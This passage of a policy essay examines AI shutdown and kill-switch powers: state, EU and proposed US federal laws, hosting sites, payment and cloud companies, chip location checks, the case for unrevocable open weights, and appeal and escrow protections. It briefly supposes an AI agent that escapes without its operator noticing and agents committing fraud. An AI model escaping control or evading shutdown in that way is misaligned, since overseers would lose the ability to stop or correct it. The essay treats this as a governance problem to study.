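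Giving an official the authority to shut down a model doesn't guarantee that anyone can do it. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that people could intervene at many levels, from a single chip to a network connection, and that a different company may control each one. Officials would have to find out where the problem was coming from, choose the least disruptive way to stop it and contact whoever could do that. Cutting off API access might be enough to stop a criminal who uses a commercial chatbot, but an AI agent that had escaped without its operator noticing might require several broader shutdowns at once.

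*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity at short notice. Even if they could, backup generators and batteries might keep the machines running, as on-site power did at data centers in two recent incidents. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. They would also need to know which building to target, and with a self-hosted model they usually wouldn't.

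### What laws can do about open weights

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. Under SB 1047, before training a very large model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down fully. An early version worried open-weight developers because they could not shut down other people's copies. Lawmakers then limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, so a company could have complied by being able to switch off its own servers. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's training or use of a model, which could have covered some open-weight models on rented machines.

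Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems, according to R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*. Later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on safety plans and incident reports, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch.

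The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2, 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers of free open-weight models are exempt from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. Once the weights are public, though, a recall order could only make the developer stop distributing the model.

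Three bills in the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Its July version let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) adds that large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit.

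| Law or bill | Main check before release | What officials could do after release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety plan and shutdown capability | Sue a developer that broke the rules |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and mitigation for the most powerful models | Order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Order a large hosted service to shut down after an incident |
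| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Published safety plan | Order the developer to suspend or restrict the model |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing against safety standards | Issue an emergency order to halt the model |

None of the powers in the last column would delete a copy on someone's laptop, so the approval and testing rules matter most for open weights. Lawmakers would still have to write those rules so that publishing weights counts as a release. S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, explicitly includes the release of an open-source system in its definition of "deploy". The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer hosted access, so it would not cover a developer that only published weights. It could cover Amazon or Microsoft for an open-weight model that they host, if they earned enough from it.

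Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay two to six months behind closed ones, developers could publish a model as capable as today's best closed model at least a year before those rules begin. The American government also can't make a Chinese company seek approval before it publishes weights in China. It could ban American companies from hosting such a model, which would reduce business use but not stop people from downloading it.

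AI companies are lobbying over these powers too. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### Must providers watch their users?

Most of these laws and bills regulate what a model can do and let the provider decide how closely to watch its users. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gave companies and the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). These incidents include a loss of control over a model and a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. One user's plan to shoot people at a school would not normally qualify, nor would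 an attack on the scale of Tumbler Ridge.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft known as the Great American AI Act defines an incident more broadly in one respect, because it would not require actual harm. The draft would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, which could leave out a small lab that gives its weights away.

Some narrower laws require a kind of monitoring. New York requires companies that offer AI companions to look for signs that a user is suicidal and refer that person to a crisis service. California has a similar law. An automated filter can do this without a human reviewer or a police report, so a sealed service could also comply.

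The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from making online services monitor all their users. It also requires companies that host users' content to tell the police if they learn of a likely crime that threatens someone's life. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a host. Even if it does, the company must report a threat only if it learns of it, so a sealed service would rarely have anything to report.

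### Sites that distribute models, and the firms that pay them

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, which can delete files and ban the people who upload them. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a message board known for racism. The block made the model harder to find, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

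Payment companies can push a website into removing much more. Civitai is a popular site for sharing image-generating models, including many models that reproduce real women's faces. Oxford researchers counted nearly 35,000 models for making deepfakes of specific people, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Most of the models were on Civitai. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content in April 2025. Its card processor still dropped it the next month because it allowed legal sexual images made with AI. Civitai also banned all models of real people that month, partly because of new laws.

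Two months later the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had organized to upload them again. The ban still did some good, since Civitai had let people browse models by name, look at sample images and generate pictures without technical skill. But the payment company had influence over Civitai only because the site needed income, so it has none over volunteers who share files for free.

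Payment companies can also regulate too broadly. In July 2025 the game store Itch.io hid thousands of adult games, including many that broke no law, from its search pages after payment companies raised concerns. The games' makers had no contract with those companies, so they had nowhere to appeal.

A hosting site's owner can also affect whether the site restricts models. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a Journal of Democracy essay by Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, notes that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, therefore also owns the main site for distributing open-weight models. It supports open weights, so it has little commercial reason to restrict them, but a government that wanted restrictions could pressure one company instead of two.

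### App stores, cloud companies and the services that agents use

App stores control what most people install on their phones, but they can't block other ways of using a model. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app removed from the country's app stores because of how it handled personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. Anyone could also download the weights and run the model without sending data to DeepSeek. The app returned in April after DeepSeek made changes.

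Cloud companies have more power, because the largest open-weight models need expensive machines that most people rent. They can cut off a customer, but they usually don't inspect what customers run. In September 2025 Microsoft ended some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit because the Guardian had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had checked its own business records, not the customer's data. The Guardian also reported that the unit had planned to move the data to Amazon.

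The companies whose services an AI agent uses may see what it does better than the model's provider can. An agent that commits fraud needs email accounts, passwords and perhaps a bank, and those companies can refuse it no matter where the model runs. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a similar control for use inside a business, called Agent Kill Switch, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An operator can stop one request, one agent or a whole company account, and the system then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This control doesn't depend on the model's developer, so it could work on a self-hosted model, but it can't stop someone who only wants instructions for making a poison.

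### Chips that report where they are

Chip makers could in principle build controls into the hardware that every model needs. The mildest proposal is a location check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question being sent, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check on advanced chips sold abroad, mainly to catch smuggling to China. Nvidia later developed optional software that lets customers check where their chips are.

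A location check shows which country a chip is in but not what it is computing. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a stronger control, under which chips would stop working without a valid operating license, Axios reported. A regulator could then refuse to renew the license of a data center running a banned model, though it would first need to find out which model was running there.

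Either control would probably apply only to new data-center chips. Gaming computers and chips already in use would be unaffected, so people could still run smaller models at home. Chip controls are therefore better suited to restricting the biggest open-weight models than the small altered ones that are already common.

Nvidia has opposed built-in kill switches, arguing that hackers would exploit them. It compared the switches to the Clipper Chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting phone calls while keeping a copy of each key for investigators. A researcher soon found a way to use the encryption without giving the government access, and officials eventually dropped the plan. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece in CyberScoop, makes the same comparison and argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure.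 The risk is serious if hospitals or power companies come to depend on a few models, because an attacker who gained control of the switch could stop them all at once. But providers can already shut down their models, so the risk exists to some degree without a new law.

### The case for AI that nobody can switch off

Gladstein argues that dissidents and journalists need open weights for their safety. He describes an activist who plans a protest with an AI assistant. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her government could demand a record of her plans. She may not even be able to sign up, since paid services generally require a card from a trusted bank. With a downloaded model, she needs neither an account nor anyone's permission. The Human Rights Foundation has spent two years helping activists use AI, and Gladstein says these activists have made apps for the families of political prisoners and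 tools for organizing protests more securely.

Gladstein calls open weights the only way for activists to use AI without leaking information to a regime. A sealed service could give them similar privacy, but a government could block its website. The protection a local model offers also depends on how well the activist secures her laptop. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone aren't powerful enough for the assistants that activists want.

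Governments could compromise by leaving small models alone and stopping companies from releasing the weights of models that are unusually good at hacking or biology. That would work well if activists could do most of what they need with a model too weak to cause a catastrophe. But if they need an agent that can write software and act on its own, the same model may also help criminals break into computers. The compromise could work better for some abilities than for others, since organizing a protest doesn't require detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses.

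The other argument for unrevocable AI is that governments can abuse a shutdown power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis for the June export order plausible but criticized the order for lacking clear standards and resting on disputed facts. The government reportedly did not plan similar restrictions on other companies' models with comparable hacking skills. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Such remarks make it harder for customers to believe that safety was the only reason for the order, though they don't prove that officials were punishing the company.

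Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, but with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure. A law can't stop every abuse, but a company can challenge an order more easily if a judge can compare it with written rules.

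The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which President Trump rescinded in 2025, put some model weights on the export-control list but exempted open weights, which anyone can download. If governments regulate only closed models, they make hosted AI less dependable and give customers another reason to choose open weights.

### Notice, appeal and continuity

Some customers would stay with a controlled service if the provider and the government used their powers more fairly. The AI Kill Switch Act includes a few protections. After an order, the company would have to notify users as far as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the secretary didn't reply within five days. The order would stay in force during this time, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the first decision, and longer if the company went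 to court.

Only the provider could use that procedure, so a hospital that lost its AI system could not appeal, even if it suffered more than the provider did. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the bill raised worries about continuity for business customers. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Making a move to an earlier version the normal response would help most businesses, unless that version had the same fault.

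The Digital Services Act is a possible model for handling individual bans. A company that hosts users' content must give reasons when it suspends an account. Users of larger platforms have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and can then go to an independent dispute body. If courts decide that this law does not cover chatbots, lawmakers could write similar rules for them. Anthropic already reverses about one in nine of the bans that users appeal, so independent reviewers would probably find some more mistakes. But they would have to read parts of the conversation, and a fraudster could learn from a detailed explanation what to change.

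Publishing the grounds for police referrals would help too. A provider could state what kind of threat leads to a report, who decides, and how often its reports turn out to be mistaken.

Businesses also need time to move. The EU's Data Act lets cloud companies require no more than two months' notice from customers who want to switch, and makes them help with the move. The law helps customers who choose to leave more than those whose model suddenly becomes unavailable.

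A stronger guarantee could come from escrow, which software buyers have used for decades. An independent custodian keeps a copy of the source code and gives it to customers if the seller goes out of business. An AI provider could deposit a model's weights in the same way. If it retired the model for commercial reasons, the custodian could pass the weights to another approved company, which would run the model for existing customers and keep monitoring for misuse. People attached to an old model could keep using it without anyone publishing the weights. They would have to pay enough to keep the servers running, and the custodian would have to protect another copy of the weights from theft.

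Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise continued access to them. Escrow would provide that access. It would protect a European customer from another order like the one in June only if both the custodian and the new host were outside American control, and the US government would be unlikely to let a leading model's weights leave the country on those terms.
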